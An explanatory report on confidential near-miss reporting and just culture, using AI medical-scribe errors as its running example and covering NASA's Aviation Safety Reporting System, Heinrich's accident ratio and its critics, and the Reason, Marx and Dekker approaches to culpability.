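# Confidential Near-Miss Reporting and Just Culture for AI-Assisted Work

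## What a near miss is and why organizations collect them

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because someone caught it. Near misses are a type of incident, a broader category that includes every unintended event that caused harm or could have. Airlines, railways, mines and hospitals collect reports of both harmful and harmless events, hoping that studying failures that hurt nobody will help them prevent ones that would. The practice now extends to AI-assisted work, in which a person makes decisions or acts based on an AI system's output and remains accountable for the result.

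In an ordinary case, a family doctor sees a woman who takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. An AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, instead lists nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody mentioned. The doctor reads the draft, deletes the line, signs the note and tells nobody. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) reported this scribe error in *One note in three*, after running 142 recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. The doctor's part is an illustration, because the audit did not measure what clinicians catch before they sign.

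Such mistakes are not rare. Ontario's procurement agency had bidding vendors transcribe two simulated consultations. Of the 20 AI scribes it later approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey said they had seen the software invent content, including medications and allergies that were never mentioned.

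Deleting the nifedipine was an override, a person's decision to reject or act against a system's recommendation. A doctor who glanced at the same draft and signed it would have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The wrong drug would have stayed in the record for the next prescriber to read, and the two signed notes would have differed by one line. In the Ontario scheme, doctors did not have to attest in the software that they had checked the draft.

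People who fix a problem themselves normally don't report it. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 staff at a Canadian teaching hospital whose guidance asked for reports of potential as well as actual harm. Most fixed what they could and reported nothing. One nurse described picking up the wrong intravenous fluid, noticing, and putting it back. She said that if staff reported every such moment, "we would drown in paperwork". Others treated each problem as a one-off. An educator recalled nurses who found their alcohol swabs dry and opened five or six packets until they got a wet one. The hospital had nothing to investigate until somebody finally asked why the swabs were dry.

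Staff also disagreed about what counts as a near miss. The Canadian Patient Safety Institute uses "near miss" only for an event that never reached the patient, and "no-harm incident" for one that reached the patient but caused no discernible injury. One team injected short-acting insulin instead of long-acting, realized it early and kept the patient safe. That was a no-harm incident under the Canadian definition, but a near miss under the wider definition that opens this section. Some staff used an even narrower definition, under which an error they had the chance to fix was not a near miss. Comparing counts from two organizations means little without first comparing their definitions.

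### The choices behind a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists seven dimensions on which such systems differ, including the policy goal and how far a risk must have materialized before anyone has to report it. Four choices matter most to the person deciding whether to speak up.

**Voluntary or mandatory.** Mines in the United States must report a fixed list of events to their federal regulator even when nobody is hurt, including unplanned roof falls, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes after discovery, and the entrapment of a worker for 30 minutes or more. Mandatory reporting suits events like these, which are conspicuous and easy to name in advance. It suits the deleted nifedipine badly because no inspector could tell from the signed note that the line had ever existed, so reporting it would still depend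 on the doctor's goodwill.

The body that receives a confidential report knows who wrote it but tells nobody else, while an anonymous report has no known author. Anonymity protects the writer even if the receiving body leaks or comes under legal pressure, but it rules out a follow-up call. With a drug error, the useful details (which product, what the patient said, how the doctor noticed) often come out only when someone asks.

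An employer, a regulator or a third party can run a reporting scheme. An employer can fix a local problem quickly, but it also decides on promotions and dismissals. At the Canadian hospital, clinical managers investigated the reports. A regulator can see across a whole industry, but it can also fine people or take their licenses. A third party has no such power over people, so they can confide in it more easily, but it can't order a repair. In the US aviation scheme, NASA collects the reports instead of the aviation regulator. Linda Connell of NASA explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the scheme does not monitor or demand corrective action, because even a subtle appearance of bias can make people less willing to report.

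A reporting system has to decide whether a report can be used against the person who filed it. Few systems promise to forgive everything, and they usually follow just culture in distinguishing honest error from recklessness.

These choices tend to go together. A regulator that wants to hold companies to account will lean toward mandatory reports backed by penalties, while an organization that wants to hear about mistakes it could not otherwise see has reason to make reporting voluntary, confidential and safe. One industry can have both, and Wei and Heim discuss mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as tools with different roles.

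### The case for collecting events that harmed nobody

*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on improving incident reports, describes the premise behind hospital reporting, which is that numerous near misses usually come before a major harmful event and share its causes. If that is right, an organization can find a cause and fix it before it leads to major harm. In 1974, for example, a US airliner hit a mountain after its crew misread a controller's instruction. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same instruction and barely missed the mountain.

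Near misses are also more frequent than accidents. Published estimates for medicine range from 3 to 300 near misses for every event that harms a patient. The range is this wide mostly because researchers counted different things, but even the low end gives investigators more cases to study than accidents alone.

After a near miss, the people involved are unhurt and usually less afraid of a lawsuit than they would be after an injury. They can describe the conditions before they forget them. Connell adds that their reports also explain how people noticed the problem and recovered, which an accident file may not. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) similarly argues for analyzing near misses in healthcare more extensively, both to find weaknesses and to learn how people recover. In the scribe case, the doctor could explain why the word "nifedipine" stood out. Perhaps she remembered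 the conversation, or perhaps she checks every medication list because an earlier draft had been wrong. An employer that knew the reason could teach others to do the same.

### Heinrich's ratio and its critics

The shared-cause premise goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American safety pioneer whose *Industrial Accident Prevention* appeared in 1931. From roughly 50,000 incidents, he derived a 300:29:1 ratio of no-injury incidents to minor injuries to major injuries. Safety trainers have drawn the ratio as a triangle ever since, but the ratio alone does not support the inference the drawing invites, that halving the events at the base will halve the major injuries at the tip.

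Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, calls that inference a myth. He also looked for Heinrich's data and could not find them. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a later edition of Heinrich's book, told him that he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from, so nobody can now check how Heinrich gathered or sorted his cases. Manuele objects even more strongly to another of Heinrich's ratios, which attributed 88% of accidents to workers' unsafe acts and only 10% to unsafe conditions. He thinks it led safety staff to correct the worker and leave the system alone. A hospital that read its reports this way would treat the nifedipine draft as a matter of how vigilant the doctor was, and would never open a ticket with the scribe's vendor.

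The deeper objection, which Marriott makes in *Triangular fallacy*, is that there are few, if any, causal links between minor and major accidents. A count of twisted ankles at a refinery, for example, is a poor guide to the state of its pressure valves. Marriott also argues that work on minor accidents does damage by drawing attention away from high-risk events.

Railway studies give some support to the premise that near misses and accidents share causes. A doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), sorted 240 events from one rail company into injuries or deaths, damage, and near misses, and coded each for 21 possible causal factors. Only three factors differed significantly across the levels of severity: knowledge-based errors, training and procedures. The thesis claims "qualified support" for the premise, which seems fair,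 because those three factors are important and, with 240 events spread over 21 factors and three levels, the test could easily have missed other real differences. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, studied Dutch trains that had passed a stop signal and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. That is close to what one would expect, since whether a train that runs a red signal hits anything depends largely on whether another train is there.

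The largest test comes from mining. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed more than 25,000 US mining sites from 2000 to 2012. They found that a site's lesser incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next, and that more severe incidents were stronger predictors. But the triangular shape depended on how they graded injuries by severity. The result also applies to sites, not individual causes, since a badly run mine may have both cut fingers and fatal roof falls even if the two are unrelated. And the harmless events in this dataset were those on the regulator's list, such as fires, explosions and roof falls, which could plainly have killed someone.

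There is therefore little support left for the fixed ratio, or for the promise that fewer small events will bring proportionally fewer large ones. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a near miss is informative about a serious accident when it could itself have become one. *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality*, from Wolters Kluwer, describes a Campbell Institute white paper that redraws the triangle on this basis, with a slice through it for incidents that could have killed or seriously injured someone. Events outside the slice have different root causes. Wolters Kluwer is a vendor, but the idea fits the railway and mining evidence.

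It also gives a way to rank AI errors. In one chest-pain consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. Another scribe turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. A doctor might delete either error in a second, but if staff have time to report only one, it should be the allergy.

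The premise that near misses and accidents share causes is, in one respect, stronger for AI-assisted work than for factory work. The same software produces both the wrong drug name that a doctor deletes and the one that a tired colleague signs, and much of the difference lies in the checking. The weakness is that people can report only the errors they notice. Dutch-speaking cardiologists report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that their scribe changed the drug pantoprazole to *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, which anyone would catch. Fox and colleagues expect plausible invented details to be easier to miss, though they did not test this. A collection of near misses may therefore contain too many absurd errors and too few believable ones, which are more likely to hurt someone.

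### One error, many users

A single mistake by an AI system can matter more than one by a person, because the system may repeat it for every user. If an AI scribe mishandles a certain kind of sentence, the fault can go unrecognized, as it did with the batch of dry swabs, when each nurse met and solved the problem separately and had no reason to think of it as one fault. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* cites a deployment in which scribes assisted more than 300,000 consultations in ten weeks. An error in one note per thousand would have produced about 300 bad notes in that time, and an individual physician might have seen it once or never.

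In an audit of three scribes, one product omitted a diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud from its notes on 22 of the 141 consultations it processed. This happened with both note templates that Fox and colleagues tried, and they attributed it to the product's note format. The other two products had no findings of this kind. Because the researchers used recorded and scripted consultations, the audit does not show how often practicing doctors have restored the missing line themselves. A doctor who did so would probably assume it was a one-time error. Someone would need to see several doctors' corrections together to suspect the format. Even then, the product may have changed in the meantime, and the researchers had no version identifier for any of the three scribes.

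## How the Aviation Safety Reporting System protects people who report

In 1974, US airlines had no shared place to pool the problems they noticed, much like doctors who each correct the same AI scribe's notes alone. After a plane crashed into a mountain that year, the government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It has collected reports for 50 years, and railways, hospitals and aviation authorities in other countries have copied it.

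### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 was descending through cloud toward Dulles International Airport, outside Washington. The crew misunderstood the controller's clearance, misread the approach chart, and went down to 1,800 feet while still about 40 miles out, although that altitude was safe only on a later stretch of the approach. The Boeing 727 hit a mountain 25 nautical miles northwest of the airport, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Trans World Airlines, Inc. Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). All 85 passengers and seven crew died, according to *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

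Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain while landing at night. They discovered their mistake only once they were on the ground. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from the early 2000s that argues for confidential reporting, the crew told United's new internal reporting program, and United sent a cautionary notice to all its pilots. But no channel existed for passing the notice to TWA or anyone else outside United.

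The FAA first tried to run a national reporting program itself, starting on April 30, 1975. In the founding circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency acknowledged that fear of enforcement might be keeping people from reporting many incidents, and that the reports it did receive did not always contain useful information. If anyone involved in a violation sent a written report within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, unless the case concerned recklessness, gross negligence, willful misconduct, a crime or an accident. The program's weakness was confidentiality, because reports went to the FAA's own offices and the form asked for a name and signature, with a box for requesting anonymity to the extent the law allowed.

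Many in aviation disliked the idea of giving this material to the FAA, which could punish them. Reynard, who directed ASRS, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that these misgivings soon became obvious. The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA did aviation research and had no power to discipline pilots. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on April 15, 1976.

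The waiver of discipline that the FAA offered pilots in 1975 was broader than the one they have today, but it did not resolve their concerns about reporting. Reynard adds that the aviation community had not specifically asked for a waiver. Pilots seem to have cared more about who would hold their reports. The FAA-run scheme lasted less than a year, so the evidence for this is mainly the recollection of people who worked on its replacement.

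### How one report travels

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's license, describes a mistake that led him to file a report. While flying himself around California, he crossed the corner of some Class B airspace, the controlled zone around a busy airport, which a pilot may enter only with explicit clearance. The controller had told him to stay out, but another radio call blocked the part of the message that distinguished "remain clear" from "you are cleared", and he thought he had permission. The mistake had no consequences, but the same overlap of radio calls could mislead another pilot in worse conditions.

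A pilot who wants to report an event fills in a form on NASA's website or mails a paper one. There are separate forms for pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators, and NASA estimates that each takes half an hour. The identification strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details, and the account of the event goes below it.

NASA stamps the identification strip with the date of receipt and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy, so the pilot needs to keep the strip. Once it has left the office, nobody at NASA can confirm who wrote which report.

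Two analysts read each report within five working days of its arrival, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are current or former flight crew, controllers, dispatchers or mechanics with at least ten years of experience (NASA, 2021). They look for two kinds of report that the system cannot keep confidential. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the writer's name still attached. NASA tells people not to submit such reports, and Reynard writes that the staff notify anyone whose report they have had to pass on.

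Several people may report the same event, and analysts join their accounts into a single record, as they would have if the controller in Accascina's case had also filed. An analyst who finds something unclear can telephone the reporter, perhaps to ask which words came through on the radio. Reynard valued these calls for the extra detail and the rapport they built. The agreement under which ASRS works forbids analysts to confirm or refute the story with anyone else, and they have no budget to investigate. Checking with the airline or the control tower would also risk exposing the reporter. So most records remain one person's version of what happened.

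Next, the analyst de-identifies the report by putting neutral substitutes in place of the names of people and companies, aircraft numbers and anything else that could identify the writer. Doing this well takes some knowledge of flying. At a quiet airfield, the runway and the hour might be enough to identify a pilot, but a report about faded runway markings is of little use if nobody can tell which runway it concerns. The strip then goes back to the reporter. In Reynard's time it came with a thank-you letter, two blank forms and the latest newsletter, and the analyst added a short personal note where possible.

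Analysts then code the reports that go into the public database under a standard set of categories. They record what went wrong and the "recovery" factors, meaning the reasons the event ended as an incident and not an accident. A second person checks the coding, and NASA destroys the original. Analysts select only a small share of reports for the database, about 7% in 2018 according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. NASA keeps a broad category for each of the others. A routine airspace slip might well be left out of the database.

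When a report describes a hazard that someone could fix right away, the staff write an alert with identifying details removed and send it to whoever has authority over the problem. Urgent alerts are called Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones For Your Information notices, and NASA discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. After a notice in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge a painted X on some pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that nobody would mistake the area for one in active use. Another notice led the FAA to find that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern, and it promised a correction. Other alerts lead to less change, as when the airport in Charlotte concluded, after a report about taxi instructions, that a ramp controller had misspoken.

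ASRS rarely issues alerts. In February 2026 it issued 36 and received 8,846 reports, or about one alert for every 250 reports. Alerts were far more common at the start. Billings, one of the system's founders at NASA, counted 130 alert bulletins in the first quarter of operation, when ASRS received 1,464 reports. The FAA and other recipients answered 108 of the bulletins, and 70 of the answers described some action under way.

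The last product is CALLBACK, a monthly newsletter that has printed excerpts from reports since 1979. Each issue usually covers one theme, such as icing or time pressure, and lets pilots read about mistakes in the words of the people who made them. It is free to anyone, including private pilots who have no airline safety department.

### The exact terms of the immunity

A person who files gets two separate protections. Reynard uses the legal names for them, "use immunity" and "transactional immunity".

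Use immunity bars the FAA from using a report sent to NASA, or any information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The only exceptions are accidents and criminal offenses. The FAA adopted this rule, 14 CFR 91.25 (*Aviation Safety Reporting Program*), in 1979. It has also promised not to ask NASA for the reports, and NASA has promised not to hand them over.

Transactional immunity concerns the violation itself, which the FAA may discover without any help from the report. A controller might have logged Accascina's intrusion, for instance, and the FAA could open a case on that evidence. He would then produce his stamped strip. The current terms are in Advisory Circular 00-46F, FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Under the circular the FAA will impose neither a civil penalty nor a certificate suspension if all of these hold:

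- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offense, an accident, or an action under 49 U.S.C. 44709 that discloses a lack of qualification or competency.
- No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that the person violated aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
- The person proves that he or she delivered or mailed a written report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

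Even when the FAA waives the penalty, it may still make a finding of violation. The pilot keeps the certificate and pays no fine but may end up with a mark on the record. The five-year condition depends on earlier findings, whether or not a penalty followed, so on a plain reading, a pilot whose penalty the FAA waived this year would not qualify for a waiver if they committed a second violation next year. A person may file any number of reports, and filing does not itself create a finding.

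The waiver has other limits. It covers fines and suspensions, but the circular does not mention revocation, the outright loss of a certificate. It does not apply to air traffic controllers, who have a separate program with its own agreement. It also has less legal weight than the ban on using reports, because the ban is a regulation, while the circular carries a notice that its contents do not have the force of law. The FAA could therefore narrow the waiver more easily than it could lift the ban.

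The FAA has already narrowed the waiver once, on July 1, 1979, after a controversy over whether reporters needed such protection. The original 1975 waiver covered everyone involved in a violation if one of them filed a report. Now each person has to prove that he or she filed, so a captain cannot rely on the first officer's report. Reynard thought the change probably saved the system. He believed the broader waiver would have become impossible to defend at an agency that also had to enforce its rules, and that ASRS would have ended with it.

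The 1975 exclusions covered recklessness and gross negligence. Today's exclusions depend on whether the violation was deliberate, so the FAA has to decide what a pilot intended. Organizations that apply just culture have to make the same kind of judgment wherever people report their own mistakes.

### What each protection does, and what fails without it

NASA's neutrality protects reporters from the people who read their reports. The 1975 scheme offered a waiver but had no neutral party to receive reports, and the aviation community did not trust it. NASA also has no stake in how a report makes an airline or the FAA look, so it has no reason to tone the report down. Representatives of the aviation community sit on an advisory committee that reviews policy changes before NASA makes them, and NASA credits that committee with much of the early acceptance among unions.

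NASA handles ASRS reports independently of the FAA, but the FAA funds the program. NASA's processing contract costs about $3 million a year. When NASA asked for public comments on the program in 2025, some pilots feared cuts. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (Wiles, 2025) reported an assurance that the review was routine. NASA received 640 comments and described them as overwhelmingly supportive.

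Secrecy protects reporters from employers, colleagues, journalists and others. Returning the identification strip and destroying the original report protects them better than a promise would, because an agency cannot leak or surrender a name it no longer has. The FAA states that nobody has breached the confidentiality of ASRS under NASA's management. The FAA is a partner in the system, not an independent source, but pilots' unions follow ASRS closely and would have had strong reason to publicize a breach. Reynard thought a reporting system might conceivably succeed without a waiver of penalties, but he called use immunity "essential". Without it, pilots who reported honestly would be supplying evidence against themselves.

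Confidentiality also limits what analysts can learn. Once the identification strip is gone, nobody can ask the reporter further questions, even if a similar event a month later makes one detail important. Analysts cannot check an account with others, so a reporter who slants the story in his own favor will usually go undetected. NASA acknowledges in its paper on confidential reporting that such systems are subject to "the biases and fears" of the people who use them.

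The waiver gives people a self-interested reason to report. A pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace rarely knows whether anyone noticed, and by the time a letter from the FAA arrives, the ten-day filing deadline may have passed. So it makes sense to file at once, just in case. This brings in reports that people would not file out of altruism alone. Accascina mentions the immunity among his reasons for trusting the system, along with NASA's lack of interest in blame.

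It is hard to say how much the waiver adds, because ASRS has never run without one. The tighter terms of 1979 clearly did not stop people from reporting, since the system had received more than 297,000 reports by the mid-1990s. But a waiver is useful only to people who could be penalized. The doctor who deleted nifedipine from an AI scribe's draft had broken no rule, and no regulator was going to fine her for it, so a waiver would give her nothing. Anyone who wants her report has to offer her another reason to spend the half hour on it.

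In aviation, feedback gives people another reason to report. Reynard argued that most people would stop reporting if ASRS did not produce results and let them see those results. He criticized agencies that ask citizens for their experiences and then do not even acknowledge them. This is why ASRS returns the strip to the reporter with a note, puts out a newsletter, and publishes research. Some of those who commented in 2025 wanted NASA to do more by spotting trends in its database and telling pilots about them. One suggested using large language models to summarize the reports. Another warned that any automated processing that could not guarantee anonymity would probably harm safety.

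### How many reports arrive

NASA had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, the last date in its briefing. It received 106,087 of them in 2023, an average of 8,841 a month, compared with about 400 a month in the early days. Yearly intake rose from 90,100 in 2014 to 107,879 in 2019, fell to 65,656 in 2020 when the pandemic reduced air traffic, and then recovered.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the April 2026 issue of CALLBACK, gives newer figures. The total has passed 2.3 million reports, the number of alert messages has passed 8,150, and monthly intake generally exceeds 10,000. February 2026 was quieter, with 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,418 from private and other general aviation pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants, 266 from controllers, 260 from mechanics and 233 from dispatchers. Intake depends on people's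 willingness to report as well as on how much goes wrong, so a rise does not mean that flying has become more dangerous.

Most ASRS reports now reach NASA through the airlines. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office, NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year. Airlines would forward some 107,100 of them from their own reporting programs, while about 18,660 people would file on NASA's website and 240 on paper. For roughly 85% of reports, then, the pilot has already told the airline before NASA reads the report.

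### Descendants that kept some parts and dropped others

The airline programs behind those forwarded reports are adapted from ASRS. In an Aviation Safety Action Partnership, a pilot reports to the airline, and the FAA grants limited immunity under an agreement with the airline and, usually, the pilots' union. These programs kept the waiver but not the neutral receiver. Because reports go to the airline, staff send in details about their own company that they might not bother to send to a national system, and the airline can act on them at once. Smaller operators can also take part. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter operators, counted 1,072 reports from 292 participating members in six months.

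The drawbacks arise because the employer reads the reports. NASA's paper on confidential reporting warns that people may hold back about their own and their colleagues' mistakes, and that a company may be tempted to suppress what makes it look bad. If the company keeps its reports to itself, other airlines learn nothing from them, as happened with United's notice in 1974. Forwarding copies to NASA solves that last problem, but it doesn't help when a pilot has softened the story because his employer would read it first.

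The US rail system, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), stayed closer to the original. NASA runs it for the Federal Railroad Administration, the rail regulator, with almost identical forms and the same exclusion of accidents and crimes. The main change is in the protection. NASA says people who report to its two systems are protected from civil fines, action against their certificates and employment action. The aviation circular does not bind employers, so the job protection must come from the rail side, where the regulator signs an agreement with each participating railroad. This protection matters to train engineers, who may fear dismissal more than a fine, but it depends on which railroad they work for. NASA expected about 4,000 rail reports a year, all sent directly by the people who wrote them.

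Healthcare got a similar system in 2000, when the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large public hospital system, signed an agreement with NASA. The department's Patient Safety Reporting System kept nearly all of the aviation system's procedures. *PSRS Reporting Process*, by Connell and Ingebretson, describes the identification strip, the telephone call, the de-identification, the alert bulletins and the destruction of the originals, all much as in aviation. Unlike the aviation system, the department's system also had a federal statute that shields its patient-safety data from legal discovery. Connell credits the statute with helping the model become established in medicine.

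NASA lists about a dozen other countries with aviation reporting programs modeled on ASRS. The first was Britain's CHIRP, which began in 1982. It also keeps reports confidential, and it now takes them from ships as well as aircraft.

The waiver was the hardest part to carry over to other industries. The FAA could offer one because it had the power to fine pilots and suspend their certificates. The Department of Veterans Affairs employs its doctors and nurses but does not license them, so it had no license penalty to waive. It could discipline them at work, and a promise about that has to come from an employer.

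## How just culture decides who is punished for an error

An employer that promises not to punish people for errors has to decide which acts the promise covers. No hospital would extend it to a nurse who steals morphine. But if staff suspect that it excludes most of what they do, they will still keep quiet about their errors. Many hospitals and airlines set the limit using the doctrine of just culture, under which they punish reckless or deliberate acts but not honest errors. The main versions of the doctrine differ on how to tell these apart and who should do it.

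### Reason's questions and the substitution test

The British psychologist James Reason published the best-known method in 1997, as a chart of yes-or-no questions about an unsafe act. The Finnish transport regulator derived Traficom's *Decision making chart* from it, and a guide from Vietnam Airlines lists similar questions. A manager takes them in order:

1. Did the person intend the harmful result? If so, the act was sabotage and earns no protection.
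2. Had the person taken a prohibited substance, and was there a medical reason for it?
3. Did the person knowingly break a rule? If so, the manager checks whether the rule was available, understandable and workable, and whether the organization had encouraged the breach or let it become normal practice.
4. Could another person with the same skills and motivation have made the same error in the same situation?
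5. Has the person done unsafe things before? A yes does not establish guilt, but it may call for training or counseling.

The fourth question is whether colleagues who do the same job could have made the same error. This is called the substitution test, and those colleagues should answer it. If they could have, the person is probably blameless. If not, the manager looks for gaps in training or experience, and considers negligence only when there are none. The test corrects for hindsight, since a mistake that looks absurd after an accident may look ordinary to people who do the work. Its weakness is that it uses common practice as the standard, so a person who skips a check passes if everyone else on the ward skips it too.

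Reason's foresight test partly covers that gap. A manager applying it asks whether the person knowingly did something, such as working while exhausted, that an average colleague would recognize as making a serious error more likely. Vietnam Airlines places it before the substitution test.

### Marx's three classes of behavior

David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer who came to hospitals from aviation, wrote the 2001 paper that made just culture a central idea in healthcare. He sorts behavior into three classes, each with its own response. PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on the US government's patient-safety website, uses driving as an example. A driver who drifts over the speed limit without noticing has made a human error, and the right response is to console the person and fix whatever made the error easy to make. A drunk driver is reckless because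 he chooses to endanger others, and Marx would punish him.

At-risk behavior lies between the two. The person chooses a shortcut and either does not see the danger or believes it is justified. For example, a nurse may skip the second identity check because she knows the patient. Marx says nurse managers regard such shortcuts as the largest source of harm on their wards. He would coach the nurse and redesign the task to make the shortcut less tempting.

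Marx also wants managers to judge the choice and ignore the result. He describes hospitals that follow a rule of "no harm, no foul", where a reckless act that hurts nobody passes without comment and the last person to touch an injured patient takes the blame. His surveys also found that hospital staff judged a doctor who skipped hand washing very differently from a nurse who did the same.

Judging people by their choices rather than the results protects the nurse whose small slip led to a death. It also means that people who report near misses can't count on a harmless result to excuse a reckless choice. Near-miss reporting under Marx's rules therefore depends heavily on managers classifying few choices as reckless.

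Marx concedes that nobody can proclaim what counts as reckless, and that the local culture decides. His example is the surgical time-out, a pause in which the team confirms the patient and the site before cutting. A hospital can declare that skipping the time-out is reckless, but if it then does nothing when surgeons skip it, skipping it becomes at-risk behavior again. He also thinks that some knowing violations are right, because no rule fits every patient.

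### The line in European aviation law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) made just culture a rule across European aviation. It protects front-line staff from punishment for acts "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and ground staff must report listed events within 72 hours, so they receive this protection in return for reports the law requires.

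A regulator may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it knows of only because someone reported it. Nobody may use a report's contents against the reporter or anyone else it mentions in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. An employer may not penalize the reporter or the other people mentioned on the basis of what the reporter supplied. These protections go further than the American waiver, which protects only the person who filed and does not stop employers from acting.

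All three protections do not apply in cases of willful misconduct. They also do not apply when someone shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional care, and the conduct causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. An ordinary lapse of attention falls well short of this. Each organization must write internal just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and employees can complain to a public authority if their employer breaks those rules.

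The wording has not produced agreement. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a student thesis at Lund University, concludes that a common European understanding of where unacceptable behavior begins is unrealistic. People within a single airline also disagree. *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers* used interviews and surveys at several airlines and found that pilots and managers had different views of where the line falls and of decisions about culpability. SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto*, a European aviation statement, promises staff freedom from "unfair, unjust or unreasonable" blame, but whoever applies it must decide what those adjectives mean.

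### Dekker's objection and the replies to it

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *Just culture* (2008) that better wording would not help, because culpability depends on how people describe an act and who describes it. He says the proposals all treat it as a fixed property of the act. One event can be a crime in a prosecutor's account, a training problem in an instructor's, and a staffing problem in a union's, and each account leads to a different remedy. He is therefore concerned with who gets to draw the line between culpable and acceptable acts.

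In *Just Culture*, now in its third edition, Dekker argues for restorative rather than retributive accountability. Under retributive accountability, an organization establishes which rule someone broke and how to punish them. Under restorative accountability, it finds out who was hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to meet that need. The nurse who gave the wrong drug might owe the family an honest account, while the hospital owes them compensation and owes her support. She is still accountable, but she answers for the error by explaining what happened and helping to repair the harm. Turner, Dekker and colleagues (2022) reported that a restorative approach improved the inclusion of the people affected, the experience of the staff involved and the quality of the recommendations. Dekker advocates the method and is an author of that study, and these outcomes do not include harm to patients.

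Those who defend a line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior reply that some acts call for removing a person, whatever the circumstances. An interviewer for PSNet raised the practical point that hospitals have to combine attention to systems with some limit on the behavior they accept. Restorative questions fit badly when the person intended the harm or will cause it again.

The reply has gained support in Britain. The Thirlwall Inquiry examined how a hospital in Chester handled doctors' warnings about Lucy Letby, a neonatal nurse whom a jury later convicted of murdering babies in her care. In *Has the NHS "Just Culture" Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026), the law firm Bevan Brittan interprets the inquiry's report as a warning that some health-service managers are so intent on avoiding blame that they no longer confront misconduct. The firm does not want to return to punishing honest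 mistakes. Its interpretation calls for some caution because the commentary also describes leaders who protected the hospital's reputation, which managers may do under any doctrine.

Bevan Brittan's own account of where to draw the line supports Dekker's argument. The firm says that only human error should generally be free of sanctions, and that at-risk behavior may justify discipline. ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit that owns Marx's company, tells hospital leaders to end discipline for both errors and at-risk behavior. Both organizations claim to be describing just culture, yet a nurse who skipped an identity check could face a disciplinary hearing under Bevan Brittan's approach but not under ECRI's.

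Dekker seems right that the result often depends on who judges, and his critics seem right that somebody will judge anyway. An employer can act on both points by keeping a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, announcing in advance who will apply it, putting colleagues from the same job on the panel, and letting the accused person appeal. However, no employer can bind a court.

### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

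*Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of Dekker's book, describes a hypothetical prosecutor who tells nervous staff they have nothing to fear if they have done nothing wrong, because he knows negligence when he sees it.

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville who was waiting for a scan. The doctor had ordered Versed, a brand of midazolam. Vaught typed "VE" into an automated dispensing cabinet, but it listed drugs by generic name, so she did not find Versed. She used the cabinet's override function, typed "VE" again, and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial. She gave Murphey the injection and left, and Murphey died.

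Vaught admitted the mistake at once, and Vanderbilt fired her within weeks. The state health department at first took no action against her license, but prosecutors charged her in 2019 after a federal inspection made the death public. The nursing board revoked her license in 2021. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

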